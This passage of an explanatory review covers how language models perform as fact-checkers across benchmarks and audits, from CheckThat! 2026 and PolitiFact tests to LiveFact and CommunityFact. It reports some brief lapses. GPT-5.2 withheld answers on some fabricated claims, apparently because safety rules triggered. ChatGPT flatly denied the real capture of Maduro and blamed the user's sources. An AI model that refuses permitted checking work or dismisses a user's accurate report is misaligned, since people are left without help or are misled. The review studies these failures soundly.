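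The winning system, described in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), searched for papers in three stages. A fast model picked 100 candidates, a slower one reordered them, and a large language model chose whichever of the top ten best supported the post. In validation tests, reordering raised the average score from 0.64 to 0.74.

Careful comparison is slow, though. In *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026*, Rashid, Baniya and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model score 50 candidate papers for each post. Their system ranked the right paper first for 58% of the English posts, against 45% for plain keyword search. The scoring took about 11 hours for 6,076 posts on two data-centre chips, or 6.5 seconds per post. At that speed, the sentences Full Fact handles in one weekday would take about 25 days, so faster filters have to come first.

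The task's score doesn't measure false alarms, because every test post has its paper in the collection. This matters for monitoring because most sentences in a live stream match nothing.

Claims with numbers remain hard to check even when the evidence is supplied. In *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, Sinha and Shrestha (2026) reached a macro F1 of 0.59 in English with a 7-billion-parameter model, but an F1 of only 0.13 on claims where the evidence conflicts. Splitting each claim into smaller ones, which is often recommended, lowered the macro F1 to 0.56. These results come from one entry with a small model, so stronger models may do better.

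The scores for writing articles are harder to interpret. Galat and Rizoiu (*UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, 2026) came second of 11 teams with a fixed template that quoted one sentence from each source after "According to" and the site's name. Every version in which a model wrote the prose scored lower. This probably reflects the scoring software more than the quality of the articles. Struß and colleagues report that articles by language models are considerably worse than those by experts, especially at building a coherent argument from the evidence.

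### When platforms close their data

All of these tools need material to scan, and platforms have made it harder to get. Twitter ended free access to its programming interface in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and fact-checkers used to see which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram.

If a tool doesn't collect a post, no later step can recover it. Without view and share counts, the tool also loses its best measure of reach and has to rank posts more by their wording. News sites, broadcasts and parliamentary records remain open, so a tool with poor platform access will probably catch politicians' claims more reliably than those from anonymous accounts. The Grok-is-this-True Tracker depends on collecting Grok's replies and on the Community Notes data that X publishes, and X could restrict both.

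Fact-checkers have also lost help from the platforms. Glauser recalls that Facebook and Twitter used algorithms to identify potentially false articles in the late 2010s and early 2020s. Full Fact still finds some claims through posts that Facebook and Instagram users flag under Meta's programme, which no longer runs in the United States.

Limited access also makes it hard to find out what share of posts are false. The 1% in the example above is an assumption, and measuring the real share would take a random sample of posts, which outsiders can rarely get. Archives of fact-checks can't provide the figure either, because fact-checkers choose suspicious claims and tend to drop investigations that uncover nothing false. More than 75% of the ClaimReview claims are rated false or misleading.

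## Tests on claims that fact-checkers had already settled

An archive of fact-checks supplies both the claims and the correct verdicts for a test. DeVerna and colleagues used PolitiFact's archive to compare live search with curated evidence. The paper came out in July 2026, but its models date from July 2024 to March 2025.

### Fifteen models and 6,137 claims

The researchers collected PolitiFact's ratings from 2007 to October 2024 and drew a sample from every year. The archive includes, for example, the claim that all McDonald's french fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland, which PolitiFact rated False. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek rated the same 6,137 claims. Each model received the claim and the name of whoever made it, and chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "Not Enough Information".

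The researchers tested the models under three conditions. In the first, the models worked from memory. In the second, four of them could use their provider's built-in web search. In the third, the researchers searched a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and put the closest matches, usually six, into the prompt. GPT-3.5 had written the summaries. Two people compared 100 of them with the original articles and found only minor errors.

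The table gives macro F1 for some of the models.

| Model | Alone | Web search | Six summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

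Standard models working alone scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, and models that reason at length before answering gained only 0.06 on average. These results are poor even for a task with six ratings, which are harder to tell apart than two. PolitiFact rated 31% of these claims False, so a program that always answered "False" would have beaten GPT-4o, which got 27% right. In an earlier test that the researchers cite, GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy, but it only had to separate true from false.

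Search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score and 0.35 to GPT-4o mini's, before rounding, but lowered the scores of both Gemini models. DeVerna and colleagues call the gains from search moderate, which describes the combined GPT and Gemini results better than either group's results alone. Search raised GPT-4o's score by about 190%, compared with the 233% average increase in macro F1 they report from the summaries.

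Adding search to the summaries did not always help. GPT-4o mini scored 0.89 with the summaries alone and 0.81 when it could also search. Pages from the open web may have lowered its score, but the search version is a separately released model and may differ in other ways.

### What the search models found

GPT-4o mini linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 44% of its answers, and GPT-4o did so in 46%. More than a third of their answers contained no links, and about 70% of the rest included the PolitiFact article. Much of the gain from search therefore probably came from finding a verdict that was already online. Even the newest claims were more than four months old when OpenAI released the search models.

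Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and the Thinking version gave none. DeVerna and colleagues think this helps explain why search did not improve the models' scores. Google's interface did not support fixed answer formats together with search, so the researchers specified the format in the prompt. They asked for exactly two fields, a label and a justification, which may have discouraged the models from giving links.

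Later Gemini models cite sources far more often. In *CommunityFact* (2026), a benchmark in five languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash included at least one link in 99.4% of its verdicts, compared with 53.1% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano. The failure in the PolitiFact test therefore looks specific to one generation of models or to how the researchers ran them, although a verdict with a link can still be wrong.

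### The verdict was in the prompt

DeVerna and colleagues conclude from the scores with curated summaries that the main limit on models is "whether they have access to the right information in the first place", rather than their reasoning. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three in 96% of cases and the top six in 98%, so the model only had to recognise the matching summary and copy its rating.

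Models made mistakes even when the answer was in the prompt. The smallest Llama model scored only 0.38, and GPT-4o got 86% of the ratings right although its prompt contained the answer 98% of the time. A test like this can't show whether a model can weigh evidence, because the fact-checker had already weighed it.

Testing on already settled claims is a fair way to measure a useful ability, since a model with a good archive could answer many repeated claims within seconds. Real posts would be harder to match than the test claims, because the researchers searched PolitiFact's database using PolitiFact's own wording of each claim. ClaimCheck's first version looked for earlier fact-checks on the open web and got about a quarter of its matched claims wrong.

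DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, for which the archive would have no summary to copy, and they say models may do worse on it.

### When the right summary was missing

The database search missed the right summary in about 3% of cases. These cases are the closest the study comes to testing claims that nobody has checked. The researchers counted "Not Enough Information" as correct only when the right summary was missing. The models did badly on that measure, often giving a rating anyway.

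The models also abstained on about 10% of claims. Since the right summary was missing for only 3%, at least two thirds of the abstentions must have occurred with the answer in the prompt. The measure is a little strict, because a summary about a closely related claim can sometimes be enough to justify a verdict. More encouragingly, models abstained almost twice as often on "pants on fire" claims, for which the database search also failed more often, so they may have been responding to some extent to the missing evidence.

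### Evidence without the verdict

A fairer test of reading would remove the verdict and leave the evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) describes a method in which GPT-4o mini deletes from each fact-check any sentence that names a rating, quotes the fact-checker's conclusion or strongly implies that the claim is true or false. The remaining text is still better than what a model would find in a claim's first hours, since a professional has already gathered the relevant facts.

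Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, avoided published verdicts in another way. They collected language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators checked the claims against web pages from an approved list of sites, which excluded two fact-checking sites. The models then labeled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

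| What the model received | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The passage that decides the claim | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Up to 6,000 characters of the page containing it | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The scores are macro F1 and aren't directly comparable with the PolitiFact scores because the claims and labels differ. But they suggest that access to the right information is only part of the problem, because both models still made many mistakes when given the deciding passage. People found the same task easier. When two more annotators labelled 50 of the claims from the chosen passages, their labels and the original ones all agreed on 94% of them.

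These two models did almost as well when choosing among ten pages as when reading one. Four smaller Japanese models did worse with ten pages, each scoring between 0.05 and 0.11 lower. However, whenever the annotators had cited a deciding passage, it was among the extracts, which no live search can guarantee.

Both models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supporting details. With the page supplied, Sonnet 5 got 67% of the direct answers right and 77% of the details. A user who asks "is this true?" mostly cares about the direct answer, so an average over all claims overstates the accuracy that user would see.

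### The political leaning of cited sources

The GPT search models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news outlets and government websites. Nearly 99% of the sources had a "generally credible" score from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. The citations also leaned left.

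DeVerna and colleagues measured a site's political leaning by who shares its links on Twitter. A site scores −1 if only Democrats share it and +1 if only Republicans do, and PolitiFact scores −0.3. The lean remained after they removed PolitiFact from the data. The scores depend on a site's audience, so a site can count as left-leaning because Republicans rarely share it, whatever it publishes.

The researchers do not settle what causes the lean toward sources with more Democratic readers. The models may favor those sources, the search software may supply more of them, or the more accurate sites may happen to have more Democratic readers. Whatever the cause, the researchers warn that the lean may reduce trust in systems presented as judges of truth.

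Two other studies suggest the choice of system matters. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), by Kai-Cheng Yang, who also worked on the PolitiFact study, sorts the news sites that AI search systems cite into left, centre and right. Left-leaning sites made up 26.3% of citations for Google's models, 23.6% for Perplexity's and 14.5% for OpenAI's. Right-leaning sites never exceeded 1.2%, and most citations were to centrist sites. If the left lean came only from the sites available on the web, the three companies' figures should be closer, unless their users ask very different questions.

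*Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) looks at ordinary search engines and reports that DuckDuckGo and Bing return more right-leaning sources than Google. The wording of the query also mattered, and right-leaning queries unexpectedly returned more left-leaning sources. Some of the lean could therefore come from the search results, before the model reads any pages. Researchers could separate the effect of the search from that of the model by comparing the pages a search returned with those the model cited.

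### GPT-4o and the claims it declined

PolitiFact covers mainly American politics in English. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models without search on 61,514 claims in 30 languages, dated from 2007 to 2024. The models could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 73%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims, so the accuracy must refer only to the claims it answered. The last two columns of the table are based on that reading.

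| Model | No verdict | Accuracy on answered claims | Right, of all claims | Wrong, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 73% | 42% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17% | 69% | 58% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 10% | 64% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 55% | 41% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37% | 53% | 34% | 30% |

GPT-4o gave the fewest wrong verdicts, but it also gave fewer right ones than the older GPT-3.5. That may be a good tradeoff for an account that replies publicly to thousands of users, especially if GPT-4o declined mainly the claims it would have got wrong. These totals don't show whether it did, but in the PolitiFact test, models abstained on many claims they had the answer to.

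Saju and colleagues also found that every model did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions. GPT-4o was right on 65% of the claims stated as facts and 79% of the opinions. Saju and colleagues suspect that the models rely on tone and plausibility. Opinion-like claims in these archives may also be false more often, in which case a model that answers "false" whenever a claim sounds partisan would score higher on them. GPT-3.5 sorted the claims into the two kinds, and a manual check found 48 of 50 labels correct.

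More surprisingly, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were both more accurate on claims made after their knowledge cutoffs. GPT-4o was right on 73% of earlier claims and 80% of later ones, and GPT-3.5 on 66% and 80%. Some later claims concern older events, and OpenAI may have added newer data after the official cutoff. The models may also have been judging claims by how they sounded. Many hoaxes sound false, so this can work well on an archive where most claims are false. It would fail on a true report of something unusual, which is common in breaking news.

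GPT-3.5's error rate also varied widely by language. It was 12.5% for Dutch and 17.1% for German, but 46% for Arabic and 49.9% for Serbian.

### Newer models on settled claims

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes an easier test of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, on PolitiFact claims. The model estimated how misleading each of 2,159 claims was, and the researchers used the same claims to set a cut-off between misleading and not misleading, which probably inflates the results a little. With that cut-off, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 91% of the false and mostly false claims but only 66% of the true and mostly true ones, with a macro F1 of 0.725. It was right on about 88% of the claims overall, but calling every claim misleading would have been right on 91%, because that share was false or mostly false.

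Wang and colleagues compared memory with search more directly, running GPT-5.4 on six sets of claims with and without OpenAI's own search.

| Claims | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, from fact-checking organisations | 53.4% | 77.0% |
| QuanTemp++, claims with numbers | 44.1% | 65.2% |
| ClaimPlus, from fact-checks, 2023 to 2025 | 51.3% | 66.9% |
| SciFact, scientific claims | 79.3% | 79.3% |
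| Climate-FEVER, climate claims | 48.6% | 45.6% |
| HealthFC, health claims | 61.5% | 55.9% |

So even a much newer model needs search for the kind of claims PolitiFact checks. But GPT-5.4 did not use the researchers' filtered search tool, so it may have found the published fact-checks for AVeriTeC and ClaimPlus. Its gains therefore have the same weakness as GPT-4o's in the PolitiFact test.

Search lowered accuracy on the climate and health claims because it made the model worse at recognising when the evidence was insufficient. Medical experts had judged the evidence insufficient for 423 of the 750 health claims. GPT-5.4 recognised 60% of these from memory but only 46% with search. On the climate claims that lacked enough evidence, the share fell from 19% to 6%. Many web pages assert a health benefit or a climate effect, and reading them seems to have made the model more willing to give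 a firm verdict where the experts had not given one.

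## Tests that limit the evidence to what was known at the time

In April 2020, Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory as false and removed posts that made it. It allowed such posts again on 27 May 2021, when more people were taking the idea seriously. If a benchmark includes this claim, a model gets the same score whether it reaches the expected verdict by weighing the evidence available at the time or by remembering how the debate later turned out.

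Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, use this example to separate two faults in tests on old claims. The model may have memorised the outcome during training, and its evidence may include pages published after the claim appeared. Both faults can make a model look better than it would be on a new claim, and the PolitiFact test was vulnerable to both.

### Memorised outcomes

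Lu and Setiawan asked Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters, to judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims from memory. They then replaced dates and the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders and asked again. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims the model recognised as true fell from 42% to 13%, while the share of false claims it recognised rose from 85% to 94%. With the placeholders, the model answered "false" to almost every claim, and answering "false" every time would have been right for 67.9% of them.

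Some of this drop has nothing to do with memory, because hiding names can make a claim impossible to check. This happened to the claim that Russia had developed a vaccine against COVID-19 when placeholders replaced the country and the disease, which the software had mistaken for a person. To allow for this, the researchers ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model trained on text collected before 2018, when hardly any of the claims existed. Hiding the names made that model more likely to answer "true". Lu and Setiawan conclude that most of Qwen's drop came from remembered outcomes.

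They are probably right about the direction, but GPT-2-XL is a weak comparison. Even with the names visible, it got 60.6% of the claims right, fewer than a program that always answers "false" would, so its reaction to placeholders may be a poor guide to how a capable model without the memories would behave.

### Evidence from after the claim

AVeriTeC doesn't record when each page of evidence was published, so Lu and Setiawan looked for dates in web addresses and page metadata. They found a reliable date for 40% of the answers, and 19% of those came from pages published after the claim.

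Lu and Setiawan then gave Qwen3-14B the same 2,513 claims with different evidence. It got 75.3% right with no evidence, 78.2% with only the pages they could date to before the claim, and 84.4% with everything in the benchmark. The six-point gap between the last two results may overstate the value of later pages, because for 54% of the claims the researchers had found no datable earlier page, so the model had nothing to read. Among the other 46%, going from earlier pages to all the evidence raised accuracy by 3.1 points, which Lu and Setiawan treat as the most that hindsight can explain.

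The gain was 9.0 points for claims without datable earlier pages. Some of those claims probably had early evidence that the researchers couldn't date, so the figure overstates how often a fact-checker would have found nothing. It still suggests that missing evidence lowers scores on these tests more than hindsight raises them.

In Lu and Setiawan's comparison, adding pages dated after the claim made no difference on QuanTemp++, a benchmark of claims with numbers. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) reports that the searches for the benchmark excluded more than 150 fact-checking sites and used Google's date filter. However, El Lahib and colleagues found later information on about a third of the pages that such filters let through, on both Google and DuckDuckGo. Lu and Setiawan's comparison can't detect this kind of leak because it would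 count a page updated after the claim as early evidence.

### How LiveFact dates its evidence

A benchmark can avoid much of this by starting from new events and saving the evidence as it appears. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for November 2025, collecting 737 events from the "World" section of Google News and 25,064 articles about them, or about 34 per event. OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote 4,392 claims, roughly two real, two fake and two ambiguous per event, and the researchers reviewed every claim at least three times.

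A later release, *livefact 2026 02*, includes claims about an explosion at the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. In the real claims, the cause is a gas leak, as Iranian officials had said. A fake claim is that the Israeli military claimed responsibility. One of the ambiguous claims is that Iran intended the explosion as a pretext for tighter maritime security.

For each event, Xu and colleagues prepared three sets of evidence. One contains articles published up to three days before the headline's date, another those published up to and including that date, and the last those published up to three days after it. A model receives a claim, one of the sets and a few sentences of background on the people and places involved. It must answer Real, Fake or Ambiguous without searching for more evidence.

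The researchers score each answer in two ways. In classification mode, the correct label is the final one, whatever evidence the model had. In inference mode, it is the label that a human reviewer could justify from the evidence available at that cut. Accuracy is

Accuracy(m, δ) = (number of claims for which ŷ(δ) = y(m, δ)) ÷ N

where N is the number of claims, δ is the cut in days (−3, 0 or +3), m is the mode, ŷ is the model's label and y is the correct one. The model's label doesn't depend on the mode in this formula, so the two modes are two answer keys for the same answers.

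Inference mode deals with the problem that arose over the rapper DMX, when Snopes rated a claim "Unproven" and PolitiFact rated it "False" three days later. Three days before the Bandar Abbas headline there had been no explosion to report, so neither the gas leak nor the Israeli statement could be confirmed or ruled out. Both claims would be Ambiguous at that cut and get their final labels later. Over the whole November set, the correct labels move like this:

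| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before the headline | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| The date of the headline | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after the headline | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

The number of ambiguous claims falls by 2,100 between the first evidence cutoff and the date of the headline, and by only 109 in the three days after it. Most of the claims that remain ambiguous are ones that o4-mini wrote to be unverifiable, many of them about someone's private motives.

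### Results at each cut

Xu and colleagues tested 18 models. The table shows inference mode for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The last row is for a program that always answers "Ambiguous".

| Model | Accuracy, −3 days | Accuracy, day 0 | Accuracy, +3 days | Macro F1, −3 days | Macro F1, day 0 | Macro F1, +3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
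| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 76.3% | 77.3% | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 79.5% | 82.0% | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.7% | 66.9% | 69.4% | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Always "Ambiguous" | 84.2% | 36.4% | 33.9% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

At the early cut, the program in the last row, which labels every claim "Ambiguous", is right on 3,698 of 4,392 claims (84.2%). None of the 18 models did as well, and the closest, Qwen3-32B, reached 82.8%. Accuracy at this cut therefore doesn't distinguish a model that weighs the evidence from one that always answers "Ambiguous". Macro F1 does, because it weights the three labels equally, even though few claims are real or fake. The program's recall is 1.00 on "Ambiguous" and zero on the other two labels, so its macro F1 is 0.30. GPT-5.2 has the best macro F1 of the 18 models at this cut, while Llama-3.3-70B is only slightly ahead of the program.

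The accuracy figures set limits on how often each model abstained when it should have. Only 694 claims had a firm correct label at the early cut, so any correct answers beyond those must be abstentions. GPT-5.2 got about 3,545 claims right, so it abstained on at least 77% of the claims that nobody could yet verify. For Qwen3-235B the minimum is 60%. Even if all of Llama-3.3-70B's roughly 1,040 correct answers were abstentions, it failed to abstain on 72% of the unverifiable claims. When the researchers repeated the test with events from December 2025, Llama's accuracy at the early cut was again below 24%.

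A high abstention rate is useful only if the model gives a verdict once the evidence is available. Xu and colleagues describe a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as aware of its uncertainty because it scored 78.7% at the early cut. But it got only half the claims right at the later cuts, so it may just answer "Ambiguous" too often.

In classification mode, with evidence that stopped three days before the headline, Qwen3-235B matched the final label for 52.3% of the claims and GPT-5.2 for 47.6%. Xu and colleagues warn that a high score here may mean only that a model is guessing from how plausible a claim sounds. They still include these early scores in the overall average, where Qwen3-235B leads GPT-5.2 by 72.4 to 71.5. Without the two classification scores from the early cut, both models average 76.8. The main finding, that an open model beat OpenAI's best, therefore depends on scores that reward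 guesses about events that mostly had not happened yet.

### When caution counts as an error

GPT-5.2 sometimes gave no definite verdict when, according to the reviewers, it had enough evidence. Of the 1,390 claims that were demonstrably fake on the date of the headline, it labelled 83.2% correctly. It labelled 147 as ambiguous and only three as real. It gave no answer to the other 83, apparently because the subject triggered its safety rules.

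This is a good pattern of errors for a public fact-checking account, since GPT-5.2 endorsed only three of 1,390 fabricated claims. But its 233 errors on fabricated claims are fewer than a quarter of the roughly 1,040 it made at this cut. Xu and colleagues don't break down the rest, which were on real and ambiguous claims, so the model may have been less careful there.

Some of the caution also looks reasonable. One claim was that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 labelled it ambiguous, saying the coverage did not clearly support it. The reviewers had marked it as fake because they judged that the evidence contradicted it. But the model had only the articles' titles, sources and dates, and a headline rarely rules out a private demand.

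### Checking for memorised answers

LiveFact tests memorisation by changing the names. Another model, Qwen3-235B, replaces the people, places and organisations in each claim and its evidence with invented ones, so that "Trump" becomes, for example, "Wannetta". The facts and numbers stay the same. A model that relies on the evidence should give the same label to both versions. The overturn rate is the share of claims for which it doesn't:

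Overturn rate = (number of claims for which ŷ(δ) ≠ ŷ′(δ)) ÷ N

where ŷ′ is the model's label for the renamed version. The researchers combine this with the loss in score:

Contamination factor = (score − score with changed names) × overturn rate × 100

LiveFact tests the factor on a deliberately contaminated model, Qwen3-30B trained on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were LiveFact claims with their final answers. This training raised the model's accuracy at the latest evidence cutoff from 77.0% to 99.9%, but accuracy fell to 84.8% when the names were changed. Averaged over all the tests, changing the names lowered the contaminated model's accuracy by 15.24 points and changed 33.99% of its labels, giving a factor of 0.1524 × 0.3399 × 100, or 5.18. The original model's factor was 0.08.

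The figure of 0.08 can't be right because it depends on an overturn rate of 1.53%. The original model's accuracy at the latest cut fell by 5.6 points when the names changed, so at least 5.6% of its labels must have changed. Working back from the published accuracies gives an average overturn rate of at least 7.9% and a factor of at least 0.4. The gap between the two models is still large, but the original is less clean than it appears.

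The renamed version also doesn't remove everything the spoiled model had learned. The spoiled model still scored 13 points higher on it than the original model, either because it could recall some answers from the wording alone or because the extra training had taught it which kinds of claims get which labels. Real contamination would also be subtler, because a model trained on news from November 2025 would have learned what happened without seeing LiveFact's answers.

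The early cut, which limits the evidence to what came before the headline, gives another sign of memorisation. The spoiled model matched the final label for 84.6% of claims, against 55.2% for the original. Its accuracy in inference mode was only 59.2%, because it kept giving final verdicts that the evidence did not yet support. A model with a late knowledge cutoff could show the same pattern.

Names affected the original Qwen3-30B in another way. At the early cut, its inference accuracy was 64.6% with real names and 81.6% with invented ones. It seems to have given firm verdicts more readily when it recognised the people involved, even though it had no information about the event. Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no difference, so the effect may be specific to some models. The effect would matter on social media, where many new rumours are about famous people.

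The newest model in the main results is GPT-5.2, whose training data ends in August 2025, before any of the test events. The November events may no longer be new to models with later cutoffs, so a fair test of those models would need more recent claims. The February 2026 release contains new claims but no scores.

### How far LiveFact is from breaking news

The evidence cutoffs are whole days apart. Xu and colleagues considered finer intervals but found that most web pages give only a date, and that using exact times risked letting in later information. In the January 2026 release, *livefact 2026 01*, articles from Reuters, the New York Times and Yle are all timestamped 08:00. A 9 a.m. post about a chemical leak and a port authority's 3 p.m. denial would both fall on day 0. By the day 0 cutoff, most of the claims that could ever be settled had already been settled.

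LiveFact's early evidence cutoff usually falls before the event. The evidence then contains no trace of what the claim describes, so abstaining is fairly easy. In a rumour's first hours, a model also has to deal with wrong reports and copies of the post. LiveFact's articles come from news searches and include few or no copies of a rumour, so the benchmark tests how models handle missing evidence but not contaminated evidence.

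The claims are also artificial. One fake claim in the January release is that the British prime minister plans to rejoin the EU single market "by 2025", a year that had already ended. Many ambiguous claims contain phrases such as "specifically intended to" or "deliberately", because the instructions told the model to invent motives. A system could learn to recognise these claims from their wording, without reading any evidence. Real rumours are usually simpler, and people spread them because they sound true.

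The background notes are meant to keep models from relying on outdated knowledge, but some contain outdated information themselves. A note in the January release, attached to claims about Venezuelan oil, calls Donald Trump a "former President of the United States", although he was in office. A claim it accompanies concerns a decision by his administration, so a model that trusted the note would have a reason to doubt a true claim.

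The researchers, computer scientists with experience in detecting fake news, did the reviewing themselves. Deciding whether 34 headlines are enough to settle a claim takes judgement, and they report no check of their decisions by professional fact-checkers.

### Real claims in five languages

*CommunityFact* takes its claims from posts on X and their Community Notes, using notes that users wrote in 2025 and rated helpful. GPT-5.5 turned each post and its note into separate claims, which count as true if the note supports them and false if it refutes them. The dataset has 15,992 claims about politics and finance in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese, of which 9,970 are true. The paper tests models on 3,578 of the most recent claims. The researchers can repeat the process whenever X publishes new notes.

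In a manual check, the labels agreed with an independent judgement in 90.3% of cases. Among the rest, some claims had changed meaning when GPT-5.5 rewrote them, and some concerned disputes such as the status of Kashmir. Because these labels are questionable, even a perfect checker would score below 1.

The table gives macro F1. In the last column, the models could search and also received the links that the note's writer had cited.

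| Model | Alone | With reasoning | With search | Search and the note's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

All three models scored higher with search, and the lowest score with search was above the best score without it, Grok's 0.72. These scores are averages, and results differed widely between languages. GPT-5-nano with search scored 0.84 on Japanese finance claims and 0.59 on French ones, although each group has little more than a hundred claims.

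The models often relied on different sources from the note writers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the websites each model cited and those in the notes was 0.62 for Grok, 0.13 for GPT-5-nano and 0.04 for Gemini. Note writers on English claims often cited government sites such as congress.gov and news outlets such as Reuters. Gemini linked mostly to Google search pages, YouTube and Reddit.

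These figures probably exaggerate the differences. Grok cited about 22 links per claim and GPT-5-nano only one, so Grok had many more chances to cite a site that the note also used. A link to a Google search page doesn't show which article Gemini used, so the low overlap may partly reflect how Google's software reports its sources.

When the models received the notes' links, Grok's overlap rose to 0.94 and its score by 2.0 points, while GPT-5-nano's overlap rose to 0.56 and its score by 1.5 points. Grok also cited a third fewer links. Gemini's overlap stayed near zero and its score didn't improve. The builders conclude that models would do better if they learned which sources people find convincing. But the gains were small even with the exact pages that settled a claim for human raters, which suggests that the choice of sources explains only a small part of the models' errors.

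*CommunityFact* doesn't limit the models to evidence available when each claim was posted. The prompt gave the date of each claim, but the searches ran in 2026 on claims from 2025, at least several months after the notes appeared. By then, newspapers and fact-checkers had covered many of the claims. Grok also relied heavily on social media in its searches, so it may have found other posts repeating the correction. The 0.84 is therefore a score for recent claims checked months later, and Grok might have done much worse on the day of the post.

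## Audits of chatbots on news hours old

The models in *CommunityFact* checked claims months after people posted them. Journalists and researchers have also questioned chatbots about events on the day they happened. The best-known of these tests involved a true story that sounded like a hoax.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why this had happened. Claude and Google's Gemini answered correctly. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Perplexity answered that credible reporting did not support the premise of the question and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

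Both answers also suggested why the user might be confused. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT's reasons included sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. CJR calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it mentioned late 2025, which is generous given that the same answer said flatly that there had been no invasion. CJR argues more convincingly that a user who had read a correct report could come away thinking that someone had deceived them.

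Wired described the errors as "expected behavior", because the training data of the ChatGPT version it used ended in September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed. It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the system searches inconsistently. It considers this a product defect, since the companies advertise live search as a way to keep answers current.

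The Tow Center's evidence comes from asking one question once, and a patch by OpenAI is another possible explanation. When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after the failed answers, the problem appeared to be fixed, and he credited OpenAI's staff. But Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, published its own test on 5 January and still found ChatGPT's answer about the capture ambiguous. That result fits a search decision that varies between requests better than it fits a complete repair.

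### How a missing record becomes a denial

A model that answers from memory can't distinguish an event that never happened from one that happened after its knowledge cutoff, because neither appears in the training data. The data does contain a lot of text in which Maduro is president, and probably many debunked rumours that resemble the question, so the model is likely to deny that the event happened. The correct answer would be that it has no information about January 2026.

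Models can answer that they lack information when a question offers that option. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions written from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025. Each question had five options, one of which was "not enough information". Without search, the models chose it for 43% to 77% of the questions. When they chose another option, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, so many of the answers must have been guessable. Wired's question offered no such option and assumed the event had happened.

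Chatbots don't search for every question because searching costs money and slows the answer. CJR explains that the platforms use automatic routing to decide whether to search, based on signals in the question and its context. The companies don't publish the rules. In this case, Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the question therefore received fewer computing resources, and the answer may have relied on old data. Such a filter will probably work worst on the biggest stories, because genuine questions about them can sound as improbable as fraudulent ones.

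### How often models choose to search

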